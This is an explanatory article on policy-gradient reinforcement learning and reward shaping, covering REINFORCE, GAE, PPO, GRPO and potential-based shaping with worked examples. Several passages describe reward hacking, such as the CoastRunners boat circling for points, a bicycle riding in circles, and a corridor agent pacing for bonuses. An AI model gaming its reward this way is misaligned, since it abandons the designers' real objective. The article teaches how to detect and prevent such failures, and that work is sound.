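# Reward shaping and surrogate rewards in policy-gradient reinforcement learning

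## How policy-gradient training uses a reward

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by acting and receiving numerical rewards. Policy-gradient methods are reinforcement-learning algorithms that adjust the program's decision rule, called its policy, in small steps to increase its expected reward. Engineers use them to train simulated robots to walk, game-playing programs to score points, and large language models to answer questions. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is one of the most popular of these methods.

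The designers of a reinforcement learning system seldom train it directly on the true objective, which is what they want it to achieve and which they measure separately from training. For a robot, the true objective might be how often it crosses a room without falling. The task supplies an original reward, such as one point for reaching the other side. If the robot earns that point too rarely to learn from it, the designers may add a shaping reward for progress along the way. If nobody can write the objective as a formula, they may train a second model to imitate human judgement and use its scores as the reward. Any reward that differs from the original reward or the true objective is a surrogate reward. Whether a surrogate produces the behaviour the designers intended depends on how the learning algorithm uses it.

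### States, actions and returns

At time step t, the program observes a state sₜ (such as the joint angles of a robot or the pixels of a game) and chooses an action aₜ. Its policy π is a neural network with parameters θ that gives each action a probability π(aₜ | sₜ). The environment then produces a reward rₜ and a next state sₜ₊₁. A complete run of this loop is an episode, and the record of its states, actions and rewards is a trajectory, τ.

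The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones:

R(τ) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its undiscounted value; with γ = 1, there is no discounting. Training adjusts θ to maximise J(θ), the expected return when the policy with parameters θ chooses the actions.

### The REINFORCE gradient

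To climb J, the algorithm needs its gradient ∇J, the direction in which a small change of θ raises J fastest. The parameters affect J only through the probabilities of the trajectories, and those depend partly on the rules of the environment, which the program does not know. A rule of calculus gets round this. Since ∇log P = ∇P / P,

∇J = Σ ∇P(τ) R(τ) = Σ P(τ) ∇log P(τ) R(τ) = E[ ∇log P(τ) R(τ) ],

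where the sums run over all trajectories. The probability of a trajectory is a product of three sorts of factor: the chance of the starting state, the policy's probability for each action, and the environment's probability for each next state. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the policy's terms contain θ. The rest have zero gradient, which leaves

∇J = E[ Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) · R(τ) ].

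An algorithm can estimate the right-hand side by running the policy for some episodes, multiplying ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) for every action by the return of its episode, and averaging the results. Each ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) is a vector pointing in the direction that makes its action more likely, so a large positive return pushes the policy strongly towards the actions in its episode, and a negative return pushes it away from them.

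*Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) named the method REINFORCE and proved that, with a single learning rate, its average update is proportional to the gradient of expected reward. *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Sutton et al., 1999) treated REINFORCE as one example of a general approach in which the policy has its own function approximator. The derivation above follows Part 3 of OpenAI's Spinning Up course.

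In the policy-gradient formula, the reward is a number that multiplies a direction in the policy's parameter space. The algorithm never differentiates the reward and needs no equation for it, so the reward can be a game score, a stopwatch reading or a person's rating. Designers can therefore replace one reward with another easily. For the same reason, nothing in the computation detects a replacement that rewards the wrong behavior.

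### Dropping the rewards that came first

This form of the formula credits every action with the whole return, including rewards that arrived before the program chose it. Williams reported that REINFORCE was especially slow on multi-step episodes and attributed this to how it spreads credit or blame evenly over past steps.

The remedy is to drop the earlier rewards, and a short proof shows that nothing is lost on average. Take a reward rₖ from a step k before t, and hold fixed everything that happened up to the state sₜ. Then rₖ is a constant, and what remains is an average over the action alone:

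Σₐ π(a | sₜ) ∇log π(a | sₜ) = Σₐ ∇π(a | sₜ) = ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities sum to 1 whatever θ is. The product of rₖ and ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) therefore has mean zero and adds only noise. Without such terms, each action gets credit for its reward-to-go,

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …,

the form that *Policy Gradients*, a set of Stanford course notes, uses in its estimator. (Restarting the discount at step t also removes a factor γᵗ from each term, so the equality with the original gradient is exact only for γ = 1.)

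The proof's one condition is that any reward left out of an action's credit must not depend on that action. OpenAI's *Extra Material* illustrates this with someone who chooses each morning, with even odds, between jogging and going to work early. Knowing what happened yesterday leaves today's odds at 50–50, but knowing that the person went to work early today makes the choice certain. The average over actions then no longer uses the policy's own probabilities, so the sum above no longer applies.

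Rewards that an environment issues immediately meet the condition, but rewards that designers assign later may not. For example, designers might assign part of the final score as the reward for step 3 after an episode ends. That reward then depends on what the program did at step 10, but the reward-to-go from step 10 doesn't include the step 3 reward.

### Subtracting a baseline

By the same argument, b(sₜ)∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) also averages to zero if b(sₜ) is any number that depends on the state but not on the action. The algorithm can therefore subtract b(sₜ), called a baseline, from Gₜ without changing the expected gradient.

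Subtracting a baseline from the reward can make gradient estimates less noisy. For example, say action A gives a reward of 10, action B gives 12, and the policy picks each half the time. One parameter controls the probability of B through the logistic function, so ∇log π is +0.5 for B and −0.5 for A. Without a baseline, a sample of B gives 12 × 0.5 = 6 and a sample of A gives 10 × (−0.5) = −5. The average is 0.5, the correct gradient, but half the updates, those from samples of A, lower the probability of the better action. With a baseline of 11, a sample of B gives 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 and a sample of A gives (−1) × (−0.5) = 0.5, so every sample equals the correct gradient.

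Williams had no theory for choosing among baselines, but his experiments convinced him that an adaptive baseline, which tracks recent rewards, can greatly speed learning and sometimes change its result. In one set of simulations, a program searched for the maximum of a function by sampling points from a bell curve and adjusting the curve's centre and width. When all rewards were non-negative and there was no baseline, the width could shrink to zero before the centre reached even a local maximum. Two training signals can therefore have the same expected gradient and still lead to different policies, so a proof about expectations may not be enough to judge a surrogate reward.

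### The critic, the advantage and GAE

The usual baseline is V(s), the return that the current policy can expect from state s. Nobody knows V exactly, so most implementations train a second network, the critic, to predict it from observed returns. A related quantity, Q(s, a), is the expected return after taking action a in state s. It can stand in for the reward-to-go in the gradient, because the two agree on average once the state and action are fixed. Their difference is the advantage,

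A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, note that using it gives almost the lowest variance possible.

The algorithm still has to estimate the advantage. The simplest estimate is the critic's one-step error,

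δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).

The temporal-difference error δₜ compares the critic's prediction before the action, V(sₜ), with the reward plus the critic's prediction afterwards. If V is exact, δₜ equals the advantage on average. If V is wrong, its error biases the policy's update, and more data does not remove the bias. The update can instead use the full reward-to-go minus V(sₜ), which is right on average however poor the critic is but includes noise from every later step.

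Generalised advantage estimation, or GAE, covers the range between them with a parameter λ from 0 to 1:

Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

When λ = 0, the advantage estimate is the one-step error. When λ = 1, the critic's intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the reward-to-go minus V(sₜ). For example, a three-step episode with γ = 1 might have rewards of 0, 0 and 1. If the critic predicts 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8 for the three states and 0 at the end, the one-step errors are −0.1, 0.4 and 0.2. The advantage of the first action is then −0.1 with λ = 0, about 0.42 with λ = 0.9, and 0.5 with λ = 1. With the same data and reward, training therefore makes the action less likely if λ = 0 and more likely if λ is 0.9 or 1.

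Schulman and colleagues got the best results with intermediate values of λ, between 0.92 and 0.99 for balancing a pole on a cart (averaged over 21 random seeds) and between 0.96 and 0.99 for a simulated two-legged walker. For teaching the same figure to stand up, 0.96 and 1 worked about equally well. They found λ = 0 too biased to perform well. They also showed that one can read the GAE sum as a form of reward shaping in which the critic supplies the shaping term.

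### PPO's clipped surrogate objective

The gradient formula holds only for data that the current policy has generated, so after one update the data are, strictly, out of date. OpenAI warns that the loss is then no longer connected to performance, and says practitioners should watch the average return instead. But discarding every batch after one step is wasteful, especially when a batch takes hours to simulate.

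PPO takes several steps on each batch and limits how much the policy gains by moving. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, define the ratio ρ = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s), where the old policy is the one that collected the data, and maximise the average over the batch of

min( ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â ).

The clip function replaces any ratio below 1 − ε or above 1 + ε with the nearer limit, and ε is typically 0.2. This average is the clipped surrogate objective.

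Suppose the old policy gave an action probability 0.25 and its estimated advantage is +2. Raising the probability to 0.30 makes the ratio 1.2 and the objective 2.4. Raising it to 0.35 makes the ratio 1.4 and the unclipped product 2.8, but the clipped product is still 2.4, and the objective is the smaller of the two. The objective is therefore flat above 0.30, and this sample no longer pushes the probability up. If the advantage is instead −2 and updates for other samples have raised the ratio to 1.4, the unclipped product is −2.8 and the clipped product is −2.4. The objective is then −2.8, and its gradient still pushes the probability down. Clipping removes a sample's gradient only when moving the ratio further from 1 would otherwise increase the objective.

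The limit has a large effect in practice. Schulman and colleagues tested variants of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three seeds each, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Without a limit, the average score was −0.39, pulled down by one task on which training ended far worse than random. Clipping with ε = 0.2 scored 0.82, and variants that penalised divergence between the new and old policies scored between 0.62 and 0.74. Each average covers only 21 runs, so the results suggest but do not establish that clipping is better than the penalties. Its lead over unrestricted updates is hard to attribute to chance. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) presents the same clipped objective, with a learned value function and GAE, as the standard form of PPO, which it aims to change.

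### Surrogate objective and surrogate reward

The word "surrogate" has two easily confused uses here. A surrogate objective is part of the algorithm and replaces J(θ) during one round of updates, because J is awkward to optimise from a fixed batch. A surrogate reward is part of the designers' setup of the task and replaces the original reward or the true objective for the whole of training. PPO would still maximise a clipped surrogate objective even with a reward that measured the true objective perfectly, and switching from PPO to REINFORCE would not fix a flawed reward.

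*Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) divides each PPO iteration into an outer part, which collects data and estimates advantages, and an inner loop, which uses those advantages to optimise the policy. The reward is used in the outer part to calculate the advantages. The inner loop then optimises the surrogate objective while holding the advantages fixed.

Clipping therefore does not protect against a bad reward. If the +2 in the example above is an error in the reward and the true objective would give −2, clipping only takes away the incentive to go past 0.30 in this iteration. The next iteration starts from 0.30 and allows up to 0.36, and after seven iterations at the limit the wrong action has a probability of about 0.9.

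### Language models

A language model fits this scheme with little change. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the policy is the model itself. An episode is one complete answer. The reward is usually a single score given at the end by a learned reward model or an automatic check, such as comparing a number with the known solution. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a model for mathematical reasoning, points out that scoring only the last token makes it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token. The critic also takes substantial memory and computation. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that it is often as large as the policy.

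*DeepSeekMath* introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does not use a critic. For each question, the model generates a group of answers, 64 in that paper. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and uses the result as the advantage of every token in that answer. If one answer in four is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each token gets an advantage of about +1.73 in the correct answer and about −0.58 in the others. GRPO then applies PPO's clipped objective as before and adds a penalty to the loss for diverging from a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the initial policy.

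The group mean is not quite a baseline in the sense used above, since it includes the reward of the answer being scored. This has a small effect. With G answers, it multiplies the expected gradient by (G − 1)/G, which shortens the step without changing its direction. Dividing by the standard deviation matters more, because it gives some questions more weight than others. When every answer in a group is correct, or none is, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) observes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that GRPO often uses far more answers per prompt than earlier methods, since an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the rest of its group.

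Reinforcement learning with GRPO raised the DeepSeekMath model's accuracy from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 82.9% to 88.2% on the easier GSM8K. These figures compare the model before and after reinforcement learning, so they do not isolate the effect of removing the critic.

### Where the signal departs from the objective

All these methods compute advantages from rewards, then use the advantages to adjust the probabilities of actions. The training signal can diverge from the true objective at any point before the advantages are final.

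Designers add terms to the reward. For their two-legged walker, Schulman and colleagues rewarded forward speed, subtracted small penalties for joint torque and impact, and added 0.2 at every step. An episode ended when the walker fell, so the longer it stayed upright, the more often it received the 0.2. The total therefore depended on the walker's actions, unlike a baseline. They added the 0.2 because the penalties might otherwise have made an early fall the best policy.

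They also move rewards, for instance by spreading a final score over the steps that led to it. This can change each action's reward-to-go even if the total stays the same. Assigning rewards in hindsight can also make the rewards before an action depend on that action, in which case the gradient estimate can't simply leave them out.

Rescaling the reward is also common, and sometimes happens inside the algorithm, where a designer may not think of it as changing the reward. Multiplying every reward by the same positive constant preserves the ranking of policies, but capping large rewards, or dividing rewards by a number that varies from question to question as GRPO does, can change it.

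When the reward comes from a learned model, it is accurate only on behaviour similar to the model's training data, but the policy's behaviour changes with every update. Hand-written rewards have long caused problems too. Williams found that his networks often needed a carefully chosen reward function to reach a solution, because some of the more obvious choices had severe false maxima.

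## Stating the objective and adding bonuses by hand

The designers first express the true objective as a number. For the robot that must cross a room, this could be the share of 100 test runs in which it reaches the far wall without falling. They can check this number as often as they like during training, but they keep it out of the reward. Once a policy trains on a number, that number may rise because the policy behaves better or only because it has found another way to raise the number, and the designers need a second measure to tell which.

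*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) introduced a set of small test environments. In some of them, the program trains on a visible reward, while a performance function hidden from it measures how well it does what the designers wanted. With some tuning, two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did badly on the performance function, a failure that the training reward alone would not have revealed.

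### Why the original reward may not be enough

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) explains that even when a measure of success exists, designers often don't use a reward that matches it exactly, because such rewards tend to be sparse, for example 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and are hard to learn from. With that reward, every return is zero until the program first succeeds. REINFORCE then multiplies every direction by zero, and a critic trained on those returns soon predicts zero everywhere, so the advantages are zero too.

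How much this matters depends on how often the untrained program succeeds by accident. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, trained PPO on DoorKey, a grid puzzle in which the program must pick up a key, open a door and walk to a goal square. After 3,000 episodes with only the sparse reward, its success rate was 99.8% on a 5×5 grid but 2.3% on an 8×8 grid with the same three subgoals.

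A long delay between action and reward slows learning even when success is common. If the reward arrives hundreds of actions later, the reward-to-go of an early action also includes the random variation from everything in between, so it takes many episodes to tell whether that action helped. Shaping rewards are meant to ease both problems.

### A corridor and a bonus

A corridor has positions 0, 1 and 2, with a goal one place to the right of position 2. The program starts at 0 and moves one place left or right at each step. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The direct route takes three steps, so its return is 0.9² × 1 = 0.81, the highest any policy can achieve.

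Now suppose the designers add 0.5 for every step to the right, since right is where the goal is. The direct route earns

0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 + 0.81 = 2.165.

But the program can also walk to position 2, step back to 1, step forward to 2, and repeat this for ever. It collects 0.5 and 0.45 on the way there and then another bonus on every second step:

0.5 + 0.45 + 0.5 × (0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + 0.9⁷ + …) = 0.95 + 0.3645 / 0.19 ≈ 2.868.

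The best policy under the new reward never reaches the goal. Its return under the original reward is zero.

A smaller bonus b would have been safe. At position 2, finishing gives an immediate reward of 1 + b, while stepping back and forth is worth γb / (1 − γ²). With γ = 0.9, finishing is worth more as long as b is below about 0.27. With γ = 0.99, the limit drops to about 0.02 because later bonuses are discounted less. With no discounting, any positive bonus makes the loop better. With a bonus of 0.1, the agent therefore does better by finishing at γ = 0.9 but by looping at γ = 0.99, even though the reward function is the same.

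To judge a reward function, a reader therefore also needs to know the discount factor and the rules for ending an episode. Published work often leaves these out. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined ten papers on self-driving and found that only one thoroughly described its reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and time-step duration.

Another repair is to penalize steps to the left. If each one gives a reward of −0.5, every trip from position 2 to 1 and back gives −0.5 and then 0.45 after discounting, a net loss of 0.05. Finishing is then the best policy again. Potential-based shaping generalizes this repair.

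### A bicycle, a soccer robot and a boat

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) made the same mistake as in the corridor example. They wanted a program to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point, because one half of each circle earned reward and the other half incurred no penalty. They added that circles of a certain radius are physically very stable on a bicycle. Their algorithm, Sarsa, learns the values of actions and is not a policy-gradient method, but the loop would have earned reward under any algorithm that maximises the sum of rewards.

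Andrew Ng and colleagues described a similar failure in a robot that was supposed to play soccer. In the version that Parr (2024) gives to students at Brown University in *Shaping*, the natural reward is for scoring goals, and the designers add a reward for getting the ball. The robot "vibrates" against the ball, touching it repeatedly, and never tries to score. Parr also changes the bicycle story, replacing the bonus for approaching the goal with one for balancing. This creates a different problem. If turning towards the goal risks a fall and the bonus for staying upright is large enough, the program gets the most reward by never turning.

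OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, a program that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the route. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. Instead, the program circled in a lagoon, knocking over three targets and timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but the program scored on average 20% higher than human players.

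By OpenAI's account, the points in CoastRunners were the game's own score and the researchers had added nothing, although DeepMind (2020) presents it as a case of reward shaping that changed the best policy. With the bicycle and the soccer robot, the designers could go back to the original reward and shape it more carefully. In CoastRunners, the original reward was already wrong, so a method guaranteed to preserve its best policies would have kept the boat circling. Only a separate measure, such as how many races the boat finishes, would reveal the problem.

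### Paying for time

Some rewards depend only on the length of the episode, such as the 0.2 per step that Schulman and colleagues gave their two-legged walker. An amount c given at every step for ever is worth c / (1 − γ), and a program that ends its episode gives up the rest of that sum. That suited the walker, which was meant to stay upright. In the corridor, however, 0.2 per step is worth 2 to a program that wanders for ever and 0.54 to one that takes the direct route. The direct route's total is 1.35, so wandering scores higher. Wang and colleagues also note that repeated bonuses can favour delaying the end of an episode. They consider a one-time milestone bonus less dangerous because the program can't accumulate it, though it too can change which behaviour scores best.

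A penalty per step has the opposite effect. In the original corridor, the penalty is safe at any size, because wandering forever returns less than walking to the goal. But suppose there is also a pit beside the starting position that ends the episode with no reward. With a penalty of 0.5 per step, the direct route now returns 0.81 − 1.355 = −0.545 and jumping into the pit returns −0.5, so the best policy is to jump.

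Even a penalty that leaves the best policy unchanged can push training toward a worse one. With a penalty of 0.1, the direct route is worth 0.539 and the pit −0.1, so the goal is better. But an untrained program doesn't take the direct route. If it wanders for 20 steps before reaching the goal, its penalties add up to 0.878 and the goal is worth only 0.135 after discounting, for a total of −0.743. Policy-gradient updates compare actions by how the current policy would continue from them, so here they favor the pit. The program may learn to jump into it before it has ever walked straight to the goal.

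Length penalties can cause the same problem in reasoning models, which are language models that write out long working before they answer. Long answers use more computing time, so developers may subtract a small amount from the reward for every token. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, with a penalty of 0.0005 per token. On one question, the model is right 90% of the time after 1,000 tokens and 60% of the time after 200. The long answer has an expected reward of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and the short one 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so training favours the less accurate answer. With a penalty of 0.0002 per token, the long answer has the higher expected reward, 0.70 compared with 0.56.

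A flat length penalty does the most damage on hard questions. If 1,000 tokens of working give only a 10% chance of success, then at 0.0005 per token the attempt has an expected reward of −0.4. Giving up at once gets about zero, so the policy can get stuck giving up. Designers can avoid this by penalising length only when the answer is correct. The expected reward for the attempt is then 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.05, slightly better than giving up. On the first question, the short answer still has the higher expected reward, 0.54 to 0.45, so the size of the penalty needs care under either scheme.

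With GRPO, even a tiny length penalty can put strong pressure on the model to be brief on questions it already answers reliably. If a group contains four correct answers with 400, 500, 600 and 700 tokens, their advantages are all zero without a length penalty. With one, length accounts for all the differences in reward, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty. The advantages are about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 whether the penalty is 0.0005 per token or a hundredth of that. Designers should track accuracy and length separately, and look at hard questions on their own.

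### Tuning by trial and error

Despite these traps, hand-shaped rewards have worked at very large scale. OpenAI Five, the program that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, learned through PPO from a weighted sum of many terms, covering both winning and intermediate events such as gaining gold, losing health and destroying towers. A match takes thousands of decisions, so a reward for winning alone would have been very sparse. The designers subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each player's, so that the two sides could not both gain reward by prolonging a match. They scaled rewards down as a match went on, because stronger characters collect more of everything late in the game. Over the course of training, they also gradually changed a setting called team spirit so that each character's reward depended less on its own gains and more on the team's. Matches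 against professionals tested all these choices together, but not the effect of any single term.

Most designers have far less computing power and tune the reward by hand. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* reports accounts of the design process behind eight publications. All eight teams started with a weighted sum, then adjusted the weights or changed the terms until the algorithm learned a policy they found satisfactory.

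In computational experiments, Booth and colleagues confirmed that this habit can lead designers to overfit a reward function to a learning algorithm and its hyperparameters, the settings that designers choose and the program does not learn. They also found evidence of this when they observed experts designing rewards under controlled conditions. In the corridor, for example, a designer who tunes the bonus with γ = 0.9 may settle on 0.1, see the program reach the goal every time, and publish the reward. Someone who reuses it with γ = 0.99 then gets a program that paces up and down. Overfitting also makes comparisons between algorithms less trustworthy, since a reward tuned on one of them may make that one look better than it is.

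The experts also typically judged each state-action pair by itself and gave the better ones more reward. But the algorithm maximises cumulative reward, and that total can be wrong even when each judgement is sensible. In the corridor, a step to the right is better than a step to the left from every position, so someone who scores single steps will not notice the loop.

A designer who compares whole trajectories will notice this problem, and can do so before training. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a metric that measures how well a person's preferences between distributions of trajectories agree with the preferences that a reward function implies. For the corridor, one comparison is enough. Any person would prefer the direct route to endless pacing, but the reward with the 0.5 bonus scores pacing at 2.868 and the direct route at 2.165. The metric may be unreliable,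 and could mislead the designer, if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person really believes.

### Rewards written by language models

Designers can also ask a language model to write the reward. Wang and colleagues cite two earlier systems that do this. Eureka runs an evolutionary search over hundreds of candidate reward programs in simulation, and Text2Reward writes a dense reward from a task description. Wang and colleagues investigated why such rewards fail. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a description of each environment, had it write a Python function that adds bonuses to the original reward, and trained PPO on the result. They measured task success separately from the shaped reward. In a second version, the language model could revise its function up to three times after short trial runs. The table gives success rates on five of their nine grid puzzles, averaged over ten random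 seeds.

| Puzzle | Original reward only | Written once | Written and revised | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

On the last two puzzles, where the original reward already worked some of the time, every added reward lowered the average. On DoorKey 8×8, the 58.3% averages results from very good and very bad rewards. Wang and colleagues trained every combination of five reward functions and five random seeds on that puzzle and estimated that the choice of function explained 96% of the variation (interval 66% to 100%).

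The bad functions had familiar faults. One gave a reward of 0.02 for every forward step, and the program walked in circles, collecting a high reward but solving the puzzle only about 5% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.99, receiving 0.02 at every step forever is worth 2, while reaching the goal gives at most 1. Wang and colleagues call this reward flooding. Other functions contained errors about the environment, such as mixing up the numbers that stand for the actions. More rarely, the bonuses seemed too small to have any effect.

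Their repair procedure checks for these faults automatically. After a trial run of 500 episodes, it raises one warning if the average shaped reward is above 0.5 while the success rate is below 20%, and another if both are very low. The language model then rewrites the function using the warnings. The trial runs add training time, but that doesn't explain the gains, because the success rate on DoorKey 8×8 was only 4.7% with the same total of 4,500 episodes and no shaping.

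It is less clear whether the warnings themselves caused the improvement. When the language model received the raw results and a request to improve, but no advice about typical faults, success fell to 68.6% on DoorKey 8×8 and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. When it received a fixed list of common faults but no diagnosis of its own function, success reached 87.6% and 70.7%, and the remaining gap to the full procedure could be due to chance. In a stricter test, Wang and colleagues included the list and a complete description of the environment in the first request, and compared the first function with the revised one for three language models on two puzzles. Claude Opus 5 improved from 84.2% to 99.9% on KeyCorridor, while Haiku fell from 52.1% to 46.5%. None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A designer with little time would probably gain most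 from improving the first request.

The warnings can also do harm. In tests with three seeds each, switching off the warning about high reward and low success raised the success rate on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%, apparently because false alarms had led the language model to rewrite functions that were working. The clearest failure came on simulated running and hopping, where the software had no criterion for success. It recorded a success rate of zero on every run despite average rewards of around 2,000, so the warning appeared every time and the language model kept removing reward terms that helped. On the hopping task, the repair procedure ended with an average return of 525, compared with 882 from training on the default reward for the same total number of episodes.

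## Checking whether a changed reward keeps the same optimal policies

A trial run can reveal a bad bonus only after training, and only for the discount factor and termination rules used in that run. For one family of bonuses, designers can know before training that the optimal policies will stay the same, a property called policy invariance. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) defined this family in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* and proved that no other added reward preserves the optimal policies in every environment.

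The method needs a potential function Φ(s), which gives each state a number, usually a guess at how promising the state is. A move from s to s' then earns, on top of the original reward,

F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

Moving to a much more promising state earns a bonus, and moving back incurs a penalty of about the same size. The penalty for steps to the left, which fixed the corridor problem earlier, worked roughly this way.

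### The theorem and why the bonus cancels

By the theorem, if the added reward has the form above, the changed task and the original task have the same optimal policies. This holds for any original reward and any transition rule (the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to the next). If the added reward has any other form, the best policy changes for some transition rule and some original reward.

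To prove the first half, take a trajectory that visits states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ and add up its discounted bonuses:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

Each potential between the first and last appears twice, with opposite signs and the same power of γ, so it cancels. The term γⁿΦ(sₙ) vanishes if the final state has potential zero, or if the episode never ends, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which no action can affect because s₀ is set before the program acts. The expected return of every policy therefore shifts by the same amount, so their ranking does not change.

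The same sum applies from any later state. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) state in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that V(s) and Q(s, a) both fall by Φ(s), so their difference, the advantage, does not change. A policy whose return was 0.1 below the best return is still 0.1 below it after shaping.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, presents a proof using the Bellman equation. This equation sets an action's value equal to its expected reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides turns the original task's equation into the shaped task's equation. The shaped task's optimal action values are therefore Q(s, a) − Φ(s), and the highest-valued action in each state stays the same.

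### Why no other form is safe everywhere

Proving the second half of the theorem requires a counterexample for every bonus that is not potential-based. Suppose a bonus gives 0.2 more for action a than for action b, although both lead from the same state to the same next state. In a task where the original reward gives 0.1 more for b and the two actions are otherwise alike, adding the bonus changes the best action from b to a.

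Now suppose the bonus F(s, s') depends only on the two states. Let z be a state that ends the episode, and define Φ(z) = 0 and Φ(s) = −F(s, z). With this choice, every move into z fits the formula. If every other move fits too, the bonus was potential-based all along. Otherwise, some move from s to another state u pays an amount that differs from γΦ(u) − Φ(s) by d. Build a task in which the program can go from s straight to z or go through u first. The bonuses on the two routes add up to

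- through u: F(s, u) + γF(u, z) = F(s, u) − γΦ(u)
- straight to z: F(s, z) = −Φ(s)

and these differ by exactly d. Let the original reward favour the route with the smaller bonus by half the size of d. That route is best in the original task and worse in the shaped one. (A bonus that misbehaves only when the program stays where it is needs a slightly different construction.)

This argument constructs a task in which the bonus fails, but a designer usually has one particular task, where a bonus that is not potential-based may do no harm. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, a bonus of 0.1 for each step to the right is not potential-based, yet walking to the goal remains the best policy. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, prove that every non-trivial environment has harmless bonuses outside the potential-based form they study. But the corridor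 bonus is no longer harmless at γ = 0.99, so a designer who uses such a bonus has to check it again whenever the discount or the environment changes.

Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, consider designers who know that certain moves are impossible, such as jumping diagonally across a grid, but know nothing else about the transition rule. Under certain conditions on the moves that remain possible, potential-based shaping is still the only addition to the reward that is guaranteed to keep the same optimal policies.

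Jenner and colleagues compare potentials to those in physics, where the energy needed to climb a hill depends on the heights at the two ends and not on the path between them. This suggests a quick test, which is to add up only the discounted bonuses, without the original reward, along two complete trajectories with the same start. A potential-based bonus gives the same total for both. The 0.5 bonus in the corridor fails because it gives 1.355 for the direct route and 2.868 for endless pacing.

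### Repairing the corridor

The corridor has a goal worth 1 just beyond position 2. If the potential is 0 at the goal and 0.5 times the position number elsewhere, the moves earn the following rewards with γ = 0.9.

| Move | Shaping reward | Original reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 2 to goal | −1.00 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 to 1 | −0.55 | 0 | −0.55 |
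| 1 to 0 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |

The direct route earns 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.81 × 0 = 0.81, the same as without shaping. A program that walks to position 2 and then paces between 2 and 1 also collects 0.81 in its first two steps. But each round trip after that adds −0.55 + 0.9 × 0.40 = −0.19, and for endless pacing these losses come to

0.81 × (−0.19) / (1 − 0.81) = −0.81.

The total is 0, as it was under the original reward.

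The step into the goal now earns nothing, because the potential at position 2 equals the goal reward. This does not change which policy is best, but *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) advises keeping the potential below the goal reward so that reaching the goal still earns something. It limits the potential to 0.9 for a goal worth 1.

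Klassen's slides also explain that the ideal potential for each state is the best return the program can get from it. In the corridor, that is 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for positions 0, 1 and 2. With this potential, every step to the right earns exactly 0, while a step back earns −0.171 from position 1 and −0.19 from position 2. The program can therefore pick the best action from the next reward alone.

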